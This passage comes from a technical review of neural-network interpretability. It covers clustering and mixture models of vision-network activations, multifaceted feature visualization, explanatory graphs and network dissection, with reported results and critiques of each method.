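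That common set of 2,000 atoms can't come close to the detail of WordNet, which distinguishes about 118,000 concepts. Adding more atoms didn't help, according to Khodak and colleagues, because beyond a few thousand the atoms became repetitive. To get finer senses, they brought clustering back. For each word and each of its atoms, they searched for a small group of words close to one another, to the word and to the atom. This separated Fox News, the television channel, from 20th Century Fox, the film company, which the atoms alone couldn't do.

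By 2018 language researchers were moving to a different solution, which Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar's survey describes as an emerging branch. Systems such as ELMo run a neural network over the whole sentence and use its internal states to compute a new vector for each occurrence of a word. "Tie" then gets different vectors in a football report and a clothing catalogue, so researchers no longer have a single vector to split.

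## Clustering and mixture models of whole layers in vision networks, 2013–2020

Unlike word embeddings that give each word a single vector, a convolutional image classifier computes a new activation vector at every position of every image, so researchers had plenty of vectors to study. They disagreed about whether to interpret those vectors one unit at a time or as wholes, and borrowed terms from an old debate in neuroscience. A "grandmother cell" is a neuron that responds only to one specific thing, such as your grandmother's face. In a "population code", the joint activity of many neurons represents the meaning.

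### Single units or populations

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, concluded that semantic information lies in a layer's activation space as a whole rather than in individual units. Researchers usually interpreted unit i by looking for the images x that maximise φ(x) · e_i, where φ(x) is the activation vector and e_i has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. Szegedy and colleagues replaced e_i with a random direction v, using networks that read handwritten digits and AlexNet, an early classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The top images for a random direction seemed to have as much in common as the top images for a unit.

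Their evidence is a few rows of pictures, with no count of how many directions looked coherent. The test is also easy to pass. Late in a digit classifier, images of the same digit have similar activation vectors, so the images farthest along almost any direction will tend to show one or two digits. The images shown for one of their random directions were all 2s. Their result is at least as good a reason to distrust top-activating examples as to distrust units. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) measured the difference and found that randomly rotated axes matched labelled concepts less well than the original units did.

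Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014), in *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, raised a similar objection to judging a unit by its top images. If the ten images that excite a unit most are all cats, we still don't know how the unit responds to other cats. They required a grandmother cell for cats to respond strongly to all cats and to nothing else, and measured this with average precision. To compute it, we sort the images by the unit's response and go down the list, recording the share of images so far that are cats (precision) and the share of all cats found so far (recall). Average precision is the precision averaged over all levels of recall, and a perfect detector scores 1.

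They applied this to the 256 units in the fifth convolutional layer of an AlexNet-style network and found good single-unit detectors for only a few of 20 object classes, including bicycles, people, cars and cats. To count how many units each class needs, they trained a linear classifier for each class on all 256 units, ranked the units by the size of their weights, and trained new classifiers on only the top-ranked ones.

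| Class | Units needed for 50% of full performance | Units needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 15 |
| Cat | 2 | 20 |
| Car | 3 | 30 |
| Bird | 15 | 80 |
| Sofa | 25 | 100 |

Agrawal and colleagues concluded that the layer contains a few grandmother cells but is mostly a distributed code. But the units in a distributed code need not be mixed. Recognizing a sofa might take 100 units because sofas have cushions, arms, legs and many possible fabrics, each of which could have a unit that responds to nothing else.

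In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014), Zhou, Khosla and colleagues found support for interpreting single units. They trained the same kind of network to recognise 205 types of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries, without giving it any object labels. Paid online workers then looked at the 60 image regions that activated each unit most strongly, named a common theme and marked the regions that didn't fit it. In each layer, about 60% of the units had a theme that fitted more than 75% of their regions. In the last convolutional layer, 141 of the 256 units detected objects, including 15 units for buildings, nine for people and six for lamps. The number of units per object correlated more strongly with how often that object was the most informative one for a scene (0.84) than with how common the object was (0.54).

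These findings conflict less than they seem to. Each of the six lamp units responds to a particular kind of lamp, so its top images are all lamps and Zhou and colleagues count it as a lamp detector. It would fail Agrawal and colleagues' standard because it misses most other lamps. Neither group looked closely at the units without a clear theme, which are the most likely to mix features.

### Clustering the patches of one kind of vehicle

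In *Unsupervised learning of object semantic parts from internal states of CNNs*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2015) based a clustering method on the population view. They reasoned that if a pattern of activity across a layer represents a part such as a wheel, image patches showing wheels should have similar activation vectors, and clustering should find them.

They used VGG-16, another ImageNet classifier, and images of six kinds of vehicle, treating each kind separately. They cropped each vehicle out of its photograph, ran it through the network and sampled activation vectors from random positions, ignoring where in the image each came from. Most of their results concern a middle layer called pool4, whose vectors have 512 numbers. They scaled every vector to length one and clustered them with k-means++, a version of k-means that spreads out the initial cluster centers. They began with as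 many clusters as the layer has units, then merged clusters that were hard to tell apart.

The merging rule appears in a follow-up, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), *Visual Concepts and Compositional Voting*. It gives cluster k the score

$$DB(k) = \max_{m \neq k} \frac{\sigma_k + \sigma_m}{\lVert \mu_k - \mu_m \rVert},$$

where μ_k is the centre of the cluster and σ_k is the average distance of its vectors from that centre. The score, known as the Davies–Bouldin index, is high for a loose cluster with a close neighbour. Two clusters with a spread of 0.4 each score 1.6 if their centres are 0.5 apart, and 0.8 if their centres are 1 apart. The algorithm merges clusters greedily until the index falls below a threshold. This left between 176 clusters (for cars) and 257 (for motorbikes), which the researchers called "visual concepts".

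Many of the clusters corresponded to recognisable parts, such as wheels and windows. From their own inspection, Wang and colleagues roughly estimated that the patches looked alike for about 70% of the clusters, compared with about 30% of single units. They also averaged the 500 best patches for several clusters and several units, and the averages for the clusters were sharper.

### Clusters as part detectors

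A more objective test used points that people had already marked on the vehicles, such as the headlights of a car. A cluster "detects" a part wherever the activation vector comes within some distance of its centre, and the detection counts as correct if it lies within 56 pixels of the marked point. Varying the distance gives an average precision. For each type of point, Wang and colleagues took the best cluster and the best single unit. For comparison, they also trained a linear classifier on labelled patches, using the same activation vectors. The scores below are averages over the types of point:

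| Vehicle | Clusters after merging | Best unit | Best cluster | Supervised classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 176 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Motorbike | 257 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Bicycle | 237 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Bus | 201 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.68 |
| Train | 246 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| Aeroplane | 211 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.53 |

The clusters outperformed single units for every vehicle, but not by a wide margin. For cars, they closed about a third of the gap between single units and the supervised classifier. They added little for some parts, such as wheels, which one unit already detected with a score of 0.86 and the best cluster with 0.92. The gain was larger for rear lights, from 0.19 to 0.36, while for rear windows the best unit scored slightly higher than the best cluster, at 0.30 to 0.27.

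The marked points cover only a small part of each vehicle, so Wang and colleagues had people label much denser sets of parts on roughly 10,000 images. The car set has 35 parts, some as specific as "wind shield and engine hood". The clusters' advantage was clearer on these parts, with a mean score of 0.53 against 0.36 for units, and the best cluster beat the best unit on 34 of them. Both did well on the same nine parts, where the units scored at least 0.68 and the clusters at least 0.92. On the other 26, no unit scored above 0.49 and no cluster above 0.60, so clustering improved on the units but did not make most parts easy to detect.

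The comparison between clusters and single units isn't quite even. Wang and colleagues fitted the clusters to images of a single vehicle, whereas the network's units are used for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Each cluster centre also uses 512 numbers, while a unit provides only one. But using images of a single vehicle also hides some of the units' faults. Olah and colleagues' unit 4e:55, which responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, would look like a clean car detector if tested only on cars. The experiment therefore tests how well clusters separate the parts of one object, but it can't show whether they separate unrelated features that share a unit.

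### Length, layer and number of clusters

Scaling the vectors to length one was critical for the clusters but made almost no difference to single units, which scored 0.38 without scaling and 0.37 with it. Wang and colleagues inferred that the direction of an activation vector, not its length, carries the visual information. In a related test, Agrawal and colleagues had replaced every positive activation with 1. Classification scores fell from 65.6 to 60.8 in the fifth convolutional layer and by less than half a point in the last hidden layer, so which units are active matters more than how active they are.

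The best layer depended on the size of the part. Clusters from the next pooling layer, pool5, were better at finding windscreens (0.61 against 0.51) but worse at finding wheels (0.83 against 0.92). The two layers had similar averages.

More clusters gave better scores, though with slowly diminishing returns. Without merging, the mean score for cars was 0.40 with 64 clusters, 0.45 with 256 and 0.48 with 512. Merging the 512 clusters into 176 lowered the mean to 0.45. Using fewer clusters hurt some parts more than others. With 64 clusters, the wheel score was still 0.93, but the headlight score was 0.29, down from 0.53 with 512 clusters and worse than the best single unit. K-means minimises total squared distance, so when there are few centres it places them on large or common patterns, and small parts probably share a centre with something else.

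The method does not determine the number of clusters. Wang and colleagues either tried several values and kept the one that detected parts best, or set a threshold for merging clusters. Choosing by detection score requires labelled parts, which somewhat weakens the claim that the method learns parts without supervision.

### Several parts in one cluster, several clusters for one part

With about 200 clusters and at most a few dozen labelled parts, most clusters can't be the best detector of any part. To find out what the others detected, Wang and colleagues matched each cluster to a set of two, three or four parts, and penalised it if it failed to detect all of them. Many clusters that had scored badly on each part alone now scored well. One responded to both side windows and front windows, and another to both the side of the car and the front bumper where they meet the ground.

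Whether these clusters are failures depends on what the network represents. A front window and a side window look alike in a small patch, so this layer may have a single feature for "car window". In that case the cluster is correct, because the list of parts divides windows more finely than the network does. The bumper cluster is a better example of a merged feature, since "body panel" and "ground" are separate things that happen to appear together.

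Other clusters captured the background, such as sky behind aeroplanes or railway tracks under trains. These are also plausible features of the network, but they are not vehicle parts. A few clusters had no obvious interpretation.

The clustering split single parts as often as it merged different ones. A part often had several clusters, typically for different subregions, and many clusters applied only to one viewpoint. When Wang and colleagues scored each type of point only from its best viewpoint, the mean score for cars rose from 0.45 to 0.67 for clusters and from 0.38 to 0.58 for single units. Assigning each vector to only one cluster usually produces a separate cluster for each combination of part and viewpoint. But single units were similarly sensitive to viewpoint, so the clustering can't be the only cause.

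The most awkward limitation was that each type of vehicle had its own dictionary, so car wheels and bus wheels belonged to unrelated sets of clusters. The garment senses of "tie" and "suit" were separated in the same way when researchers clustered each word's contexts separately. Researchers also had to know which images contained cars before they could start clustering.

### From k-means to a von Mises-Fisher mixture

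Since direction mattered and length didn't, a mixture of von Mises-Fisher distributions was a natural next step. Wang and colleagues had scaled the vectors to length one, but not the k-means centres. Each centre is an average of unit vectors, so the more scattered the vectors are, the further its length falls below one. If a centre has length r and its cosine with a vector is c, the squared distance between them is 1 + r² − 2rc. Suppose a tight cluster has r = 0.9, a loose one has r = 0.5, and a vector has the same cosine with both centres. K-means assigns the vector to the tight cluster if the cosine is above 0.7 and to the loose one if it is below. If the centres are also scaled to length one, the squared distance becomes 2(1 − c), which depends only on direction.

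In their 2017 paper, Wang and colleagues used a mixture in which every component has the same weight and the same fixed concentration. The responsibilities are then a softmax of the vector's scaled dot products with the centres. Because networks already use softmax to turn scores into probabilities, the mixture can become an extra layer of the network, with one new unit per cluster and the cluster's centre as that unit's weights. A pattern spread over 512 units in the old layer is then represented by a single unit in the new one. Wang and colleagues noted that this is compatible with both sides of the neuroscience debate, because the same network can have a population code in one layer and something like grandmother cells in the next. The clusters were similar to those from k-means and detected parts about as well.

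If the clusters are a layer, they can also be trained together with the rest of the network. Wang and colleagues tried this and reported that it "risks collapsing" the vectors and the clusters to a trivial solution. They don't explain why, but the reason is probably that training can move the vectors as well as the centres, whereas normally the vectors are fixed. A mixture's likelihood is highest when every vector lies exactly on a centre, so the network can raise it by giving every patch nearly the same vector, with a centre on top of it. The clusters then fit the vectors closely but no longer distinguish between patches.

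### Learning new objects from a few images

Deng, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Few-shot Learning by Exploiting Visual Concepts within CNNs*, used one dictionary for all classes instead of a separate one for each. They wanted to recognise a new kind of object from one to five examples, which is far too few to cluster each class by itself, so they pooled the vectors of all the new classes and fitted one von Mises-Fisher mixture by expectation-maximisation. The vectors came from a network that had not been trained on those classes.

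They also let each vector belong to several clusters or none, instead of exactly one. After finding the centres, they marked a cluster as present at a position whenever the vector there was close enough to the cluster's centre. They used the smallest threshold at which, on average, at least 80% of the positions in the training images had some cluster present. This turned each image into a set of yes-or-no maps, one per cluster. For each class, a simple model recorded how often each cluster appeared at each position and treated these appearances as independent.

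On Mini-ImageNet, a standard benchmark, this model chose among five new classes with 63.07% accuracy after five examples of each. MAML, a leading method for such tasks, scored 63.11%. On a set of 12 classes of larger photographs, the model got 66% right with 200 clusters, compared with about 52% for methods that used the raw activation vectors. Part of that gain comes from the model of positions, which is a better classifier than nearest-neighbour matching. When Deng and colleagues used nearest-neighbour matching for both, the clusters reached 59% and the raw vectors 52%. Going from 120 to 300 clusters changed the 66% figure by only about two points. Although the classes shared one dictionary, many clusters were mostly active for one or two of them.

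### Recognising partly hidden objects

Researchers developed these mixtures furthest for recognising partly hidden objects. Kortylewski, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Localizing Occluders with Compositional Convolutional Networks*, found that their group's earlier model, which recorded only whether each cluster was present or absent, was poor at locating the object in front. They replaced the binary values with a von Mises-Fisher mixture, which also let them train the clusters by gradient descent.

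Kortylewski, He and colleagues then replaced a network's final classification layers with this model in *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020). All classes share one set of clusters. Each class has four templates, roughly one per viewpoint, which give the probability of each cluster at each position. A template for a car seen from the side, for example, gives tyre clusters a high probability near the bottom corners. Five further mixtures, fitted to images without any of the target objects, describe what an obstruction might look like. At each position, the model uses either the template or the obstruction mixtures, whichever fits the activation vector better. A pedestrian in front of a car door therefore lowers the "car" score only a little, and a map of the positions where the obstruction mixtures fit better shows where the pedestrian is.

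They trained this model and an ordinary VGG-16 on unobstructed vehicles, then tested both on images with up to 80% of the vehicle covered. The ordinary network averaged 83.6% across all levels of obstruction, and the new model averaged 95.4%. They scored almost the same on unobstructed vehicles, at 99.2% and 99.3%, but 62.2% and 88.4% when other objects covered 60–80% of the vehicle. Adding obstructed images to the training set helped the ordinary network a great deal, and reduced the new model's lead on photographs with real obstructions from 10.6 points to 3.8.

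Kortylewski and colleagues found the initial centres by clustering and then adjusted them during training. The loss included a term that rewarded correct classification and others that kept the clusters and templates close to the activation vectors. In a longer paper, *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*, Kortylewski, Liu and colleagues (2020) measured the effect of those extra terms, using a newer network called ResNeXt. The model scored 87.0% after clustering alone. Training it only for classification lowered this to 84.4%, because it got much worse on heavily covered vehicles, though it improved on unobstructed ones. With the extra terms it reached 94.1%. They kept the underlying network fixed because training it had made no significant difference. Keeping it fixed also rules out the collapse that Wang and colleagues had run into.

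Their mixture describes the data rather loosely. They fixed the concentration at 30 for every cluster because the exact normalising constant is hard to compute in many dimensions. In 512 dimensions, vectors from a cluster with that concentration would have an average cosine of only about 0.06 with the centre, so they would be barely clustered. The low value makes assignments softer, since a cosine advantage of 0.1 between two equally weighted centres gives odds of only about 20 to one. The drawback of using one concentration is that narrow and broad features get the same width. The components also lack their own directions of variation, which the mixtures of factor analysers that researchers later fitted to language models do have.

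Sharing the clusters let the method handle more than vehicles. On 100 ImageNet classes, a model with 1,024 clusters averaged 49.7% accuracy over all levels of obstruction, compared with 46.5% for an ordinary ResNeXt trained on images with random squares masked out. On unobstructed images, the cluster model was less accurate, with 94.2% against the ResNeXt's 97.1%. Halving the number of clusters to 512 lowered average accuracy by less than two points. That is about five clusters per class, while Wang and colleagues had used around 200 for each kind of vehicle. However, telling classes apart is a less demanding test of a dictionary than finding every part of a car.

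## Sorting what excites one neuron, 2015–2018

While Wang and colleagues were clustering whole activation vectors, other vision researchers kept the single unit and divided up the inputs that excite it. Most of them wanted more than sorted photographs, because a photograph contains many things at once. If a unit responds to a picture of a bird on a branch, we can't tell whether it responds to the bird or the branch. They therefore synthesised images by activation maximisation. This method starts from an image, usually random noise, and computes how a small change to each pixel would change the unit's activation a(x). It then repeatedly moves the pixels a small step in the direction that raises the activation:

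$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \varepsilon\,\frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t}.$$

Optimizing an image only to excite a unit tends to produce unrecognizable noise, as Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune explain in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019). Researchers therefore add penalties for unnatural images, such as those with abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. Even then, different random starts often lead to similar images, so a unit that responds to several kinds of image can appear to respond to only one.

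### Switching parts of the network off

Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Intra-Class Knowledge Inside CNN*, found a way to get different pictures from one output unit. They used a network like AlexNet, with five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, in which every unit takes input from the whole previous layer. The last layer has one unit per class. The two before it, fc6 and fc7, have 4,096 hidden units each. The gradient of a class unit's activation a_c is a product of matrices:

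$$\frac{\partial a_c}{\partial x} = w_c\, m_7 W_7\, m_6 W_6\, m_5\, \frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial x}.$$

Here Φ is the output of the last convolutional stage; W₆, W₇ and w_c are learned weights; and each m is a mask of zeros and ones that records which units are active. An inactive unit passes nothing back to the image. Wei and colleagues set the masks by hand so the synthesis used only part of the network.

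They restricted the mask m₅ to one region of the image, which showed how a class varies with location. The "terrier" unit produced dog heads everywhere, while the "monastery" unit produced domes at the top, windows in the middle and doors at the bottom. For the mask m₇, they grouped the fc7 vectors of a class's images into topics and switched on only the units belonging to one topic. Pictures from different topics differed in scale, angle, colour or content. They also switched off a random half of the units in fc6 and fc7. Changing this mask altered the picture more than changing the starting image did.

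Nguyen and colleagues call this the first method for visualising several facets of a neuron, but say it showed only two per output unit and had no systematic way to find the rest.

### Ten starting images for one neuron

In February 2016, Nguyen and colleagues published a more systematic method, multifaceted feature visualization. For an output unit such as "bell pepper", it works as follows:

1. Collect the roughly 1,300 training photographs of that class.
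2. Run each one through the network and record its fc7 activation vector of 4,096 numbers.
3. Reduce each vector to 50 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the vectors vary most.
4. Reduce the 50 numbers to two with t-SNE, which draws a map of the data and tries to keep neighbouring points together.
5. Divide the map into ten clusters with k-means.
6. For each cluster, average the 15 photographs nearest the centre, pixel by pixel.
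7. Run activation maximisation from that blurry average instead of from noise.

For the bell-pepper unit, this gave separate images of a single red pepper on a white background, a group of red peppers, yellow peppers, and green peppers on the plant and on a cutting board. Earlier methods tended to mix pieces of these in one image. The grocery-store unit gave rows of different kinds of produce, a scene with a cashier, and the front of the shop. The network classified two of the produce images as "custard apple" and "fig", with "grocery store" second. Such images still fit the unit, because many training photographs labelled "grocery store" show only rows of fruit or vegetables.

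The synthetic images sometimes differed from the photographs in their cluster. One bell-pepper cluster contained stuffed peppers, but the synthesis did not produce a proper one. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the unit may give little weight to the stuffing, which sorting photographs could not have revealed. They also suggest that the optimisation may drift towards whole peppers because those are much more common.

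The starting image also affects the result. In the tests, the optimisation usually kept the colours and general layout of the average image it started from but redrew the objects, sometimes changing the number of ostriches. A yellow pepper produced from a yellow blur is therefore only weak evidence that the unit has a separate facet for yellow peppers.

### Are higher layers more multifaceted?

Hidden units have no class label, so for each one Nguyen and colleagues collected the 1,000 images or image patches that excited it most, the top 2% of a set of 50,000. They then clustered these by their activation vectors in the unit's own layer.

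They concluded that units in higher layers are more multifaceted. In the first two layers they saw no noticeable facets. From the third layer on, the facets differed in rotation, pose and colour, then in the number of objects, and finally in the kind of object. They supported this with a figure showing four facets for each of a few units per layer, which they say they picked by hand. They didn't measure how different the facets were. The clustering couldn't show which units were more multifaceted either, because k-means with k = 10 returns ten clusters for every unit, however uniform its images.

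Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, tested lower layers quantitatively. They were motivated by complex cells in the brain's visual cortex, which respond to stripes of a certain width and angle wherever the stripes fall. If one position excites such a cell slightly more than the others, activation maximisation keeps finding that position, even if every other position produces at least 80% of the maximum response. They instead synthesised a batch of images together, rewarding high activation in every image and a large distance between the two most similar images.

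In the fifth convolutional layer of VGG-19, researchers could increase the smallest distance between images that excited a unit at least twofold for every unit, and up to a hundredfold, while keeping 90% of the activation. The increase was much smaller in a network with random weights. One unit responded to a dark grid at any angle, regardless of where its lines fell. ResNet-50, a different kind of network trained for the same task, was far less indifferent to position, so the result doesn't hold for every classifier.

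Units in lower layers can therefore respond to a wide variety of inputs, but a sliding or rotating grid varies continuously and doesn't form clusters. Nguyen and colleagues' claim may still be right about visibly different kinds of object, which their figure shows.

Nguyen and colleagues' method helped least with the units that looked most mixed, which were in layers fc6 and fc7. One of them responded to turtles, scuba divers, sharks, bells, human faces and trucks. Clustering separated many of these photographs, but the synthesis produced something like a turtle with goggles from every starting image. For another unit, the synthesis produced a yellow dog whether it started from photocopiers or trucks. Nguyen and colleagues considered whether the first unit might represent "something underwater" or a round outline like a pair of goggles. They tried two methods that highlight the pixels responsible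 for a response, but neither answered the question.

### Problems with the clusters

Nguyen and colleagues set the number of clusters to ten by hand, and called finding the true number of facets an important open question. *Semantics for Global and Local Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) argues that clustering can't find this number, because a deep network maps most images of a class to a single direction. The paper instead measures how diverse each class is. Diversity was very high for some man-made objects and fairly low for birds. An observation by Wei and colleagues is consistent with this argument. Class scores are a linear function of the fc7 vector, so if the network classifies two vectors as "orange", it also classifies every positive mixture of them as "orange" (ignoring constant offsets). The last layer therefore doesn't require the styles of a class to form separate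 groups.

The t-SNE map makes the groups harder to judge. t-SNE converts the distances d_ij between points into probabilities that point j is a neighbour of point i,

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2)},$$

and arranges the map to match them. If we add the same constant to every squared distance, the top and bottom of the fraction shrink by the same factor and the probabilities don't change. Suppose that points in the same cluster are at distance 1 and points in different clusters at distance 2. Adding 100 to the squared distances turns these into about 10.05 and 10.20, so the clusters have almost vanished, but t-SNE draws the same map. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, use this fact to prove that the strength of the clusters in the data can't always be inferred from the map. They also found that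 t-SNE often absorbs distant outliers into a cluster.

The pepper clusters may still be real. Other researchers have proved that when clusters in the data are well separated, t-SNE displays them. Shifting all the distances exactly also generally requires nearly as many dimensions as there are points, and Nguyen and colleagues had already reduced their data to 50 dimensions. But they could have avoided the question by running k-means on the 50-dimensional data and using the t-SNE map only for display.

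The choice of images is another weakness. A list of 1,000 is much better than the customary nine, which may all show the same facet, but it still leaves out 98% of the images. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, found that a neuron's highest activations account for a very small percentage of its causal effect, and that the inputs that produce lower activations are often very different. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) likewise says that the highest activations give only a partial view.

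For output units, 1,000 images is too many. The set of 50,000 has only 50 photographs of each class, so a list of 1,000 for "ostrich" must contain at least 950 pictures of other things. Nguyen and colleagues found leopards and lizards among the images for this unit, but a list that long would include other animals even if the unit detected ostriches perfectly. They also remark that the top nine images for an output unit usually include at least one from another class, which is better evidence of mixing.

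The training photographs all come from one class, so they can't reveal whether a neuron also responds to something unrelated. The grocery-store and bell-pepper results therefore show facets of a single concept by construction. They demonstrate that the method can separate different views of one thing, which is easier than separating unrelated things such as cats and cars.

In 2019, the same three researchers wrote that this method and others for producing varied images had achieved "limited success" and introduced extra settings to tune.

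### Splitting a filter by position

In *Interpreting CNN Knowledge Via An Explanatory Graph* (2017), Zhang, Cao and colleagues split a convolutional filter's responses by where they occur in the image. They observed that one filter may respond to several parts of an animal, such as a horse's head and neck, and so have several peaks of activity on a single image. They wanted to assign each peak to a part without using part labels.

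They reasoned that a real part keeps a stable position relative to other parts. Suppose a horse's ear usually lies 30 pixels above a "face" pattern in the next layer up, and its neck lies 60 pixels to the right of the face. If the face is at (100, 120) in a new image, counting from the top left, a peak near (100, 90) is probably the ear and one near (160, 120) is probably the neck. A peak in a far corner is probably noise.

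Formally, this is a mixture model over positions. Each filter has N patterns and one noise component, all with the same prior probability, and stronger activations count for more. The probability of a peak at position p under pattern V depends on M = 15 related patterns V′ in the layer above:

$$P(p \mid V) \;\propto\; \prod_{V'} \mathcal{N}\!\left(p;\; p_{V'} + \mu_V - \mu_{V'},\; \sigma_{V'}^2\right)^{1/M}.$$

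Here p_V′ is where pattern V′ appears in this image, and μ_V − μ_V′ is the usual displacement between the two patterns. Zhang and colleagues fitted the model with a version of expectation-maximisation, from the top layer down. They called the result an explanatory graph, with a node for each pattern and an edge between each pair of related patterns.

They also chose the number of patterns in advance. For VGG-16, they used 40 per filter in the lower two of four layers and 20 per filter in the upper two. Each layer has 512 filters, so the graph has about 61,000 nodes. *Visual Interpretability for Deep Learning* (2018) compares the graph to a dictionary because each image activates only a small subset of the nodes. But unlike the atoms in sparse coding, the nodes of one filter all use the same unit and differ in position, so two unrelated features that excite the filter at the same place would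 be hard to separate.

The researchers tested whether a node follows the same part from image to image by measuring how much its distance from the marked head, back and tail of a bird varied. For VGG-16, this "location instability" averaged 0.140 of the image diagonal for whole filters and 0.064 for nodes. The measure favours the graph because the method selects patterns for their stable positions. The comparison also selected nodes more strictly than filters, using the 500 highest-scoring of 61,000 nodes and the 500 most active of a few thousand filters. Human raters also judged the nodes purer than the filters.

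In a more practical test, the researchers built a part localiser on top of the graph and gave it only three marked heads for each kind of animal. The scores are normalised distances from the true position, so lower is better:

| Animals | Explanatory graph | Same localiser, patterns found with part labels | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 0.086 | 0.092 | 0.233 |
| Six animals from the VOC Part dataset | 0.177 | 0.177 | 0.244 |
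| 30 animals from ImageNet's detection set | 0.125 | 0.134 | 0.184 |

The graph clearly beat the other methods, though not for every animal (it did worse than some on cows). The version that found its patterns with part labels was almost as good, so much of the lead probably comes from the localiser, which both versions share. It is still impressive that the graph matched that version without those labels.

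A longer version, *Explanatory Graphs for CNNs* (2018), added a stricter test, which counted a prediction as correct if its overlap with the marked region was at least half of the two regions' combined area. The graph got 39.1% right on the 30 animals, compared with 31.9% for the best alternative, and 20.3% compared with 15.5% on the six. The test was harder for the graph because it estimated only the centre of a part, not its size.

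Zhang and colleagues called the graph a rough representation of the network's knowledge and said that texture patterns were still hard to separate. They fine-tuned VGG-16 on one kind of animal at a time, so their experiments could miss unrelated features, as could Wang and colleagues' work on single kinds of vehicle.

### Pushing synthetic images apart

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, dispensed with clusters. They synthesised several images for the same unit and added a term to the objective that rewards differences between them. For each image they computed a Gram matrix G, whose entry for units i and j is

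$$G_{ij} = \sum_{\text{positions}} a_i\, a_j .$$

An image's Gram matrix records which units in a layer are active together, but not where, so it describes texture and style more than layout. The diversity term is the negative sum of the cosine similarities between the Gram matrices of every pair of images. Maximising it together with the activation yields images that all excite the unit but look different from one another.

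The added images could change the interpretation of a unit. For one unit, ordinary activation maximisation produced what looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. Some of the diverse images had no eyes, and one curved the other way, which suggested that the unit mostly detects fur. Photographs supported this, including one of a spoon with a colour and texture similar to fur. Another unit responded to many kinds of ball.

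Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert pointed out that pushing the images to differ can add irrelevant details, such as stray eyes, or vary the images in unnatural ways. The ball images, for example, did not cleanly separate footballs from golf or tennis balls. They thought that methods based on real images, like that of Wei and colleagues, could divide features more naturally. According to the 2019 survey, there is also no obvious rule for how different the images should be or how to measure the difference.

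Fur and balls are coherent ideas, but the diverse images for unit 55 in layer mixed4e showed cats, foxes and cars. Olah and colleagues later described this cat-and-car unit in *Zoom In*. Here synthesis revealed unrelated triggers without a class label, a list of top images or a preset number of clusters.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert took neurons with mixed features as a sign that neurons may be the wrong things to interpret, so they considered combinations of neurons, or directions in activation space. Like others before them, they found that random directions were interpretable less often than single neurons, and they admitted they had "almost no clue how to select meaningful directions". After 2023, other researchers drew a different lesson from mixed neurons and returned to splitting them one at a time.

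## Network dissection and its variants, 2017–2023

Most methods for sorting the images that activate a unit still required someone to look at the results and decide what they had in common. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) automated this step in *Network Dissection* by comparing each unit's activations with images in which the positions of things were already marked. The comparison gave every unit a label and a score, which let researchers survey whole networks.

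### How a unit gets its label

Bau and colleagues merged five labelled datasets into one, called Broden, with more than 60,000 images and 1,197 concepts. The concepts are colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. Most labels apply to single pixels, but texture and scene labels apply to whole images. A pixel can have several labels, so a pixel on a black cat's leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black".

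The method then has four steps:

1. Run all the images through the network and record the unit's activation at every position.
2. Find the threshold that only the top 0.5% of these activations exceed.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the labelled image and mark the pixels above the threshold. These pixels are the unit's mask.
4. For each concept, count the pixels that lie in both the mask and the labelled region, and divide by the number that lie in either.

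The result is the intersection over union, or IoU. With M_k(x) for the mask of unit k on image x, and L_c(x) for the region labelled with concept c, it is

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}.$$

A unit counts as a detector for a concept if its intersection over union (IoU) with that concept is above 0.04. If several concepts pass, the unit gets only the label with the highest IoU. A layer's score is the number of different concepts among its units' labels.

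Suppose the images contain a million pixels, so a unit's mask covers about 5,000. Of these, 2,000 lie on cats, 1,500 on cars and 1,500 on neither. Across all the images, cats cover 6,000 pixels and cars cover 5,000. The IoU for "cat" is 2,000 / (5,000 + 6,000 − 2,000) = 0.22, and for "car" it is 1,500 / (5,000 + 5,000 − 1,500) = 0.18. Both are well above the cut-off, and the unit gets the label "cat" because its IoU is higher.

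To check the labels, Bau and colleagues used an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. In its last convolutional layer, people found 194 of the 256 units interpretable. Raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels for these units, compared with 91% of the labels written by people. In the first layer the figures were 37% and 82%. Raters accepted fewer automatic labels there because Broden's colours and textures didn't describe most of those units well.

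### Rotating the layer

Szegedy and colleagues had reported that random directions in a layer look as meaningful as single units. Network dissection could test this because it can score a rotated layer the same way as the original. Bau and colleagues took the 256 units of that last convolutional layer and drew a random rotation Q. If f(x) is the activation vector at one position, Qf(x) is a new list of 256 numbers, each a weighted sum of all the old ones. They then dissected the new numbers as if they were units.

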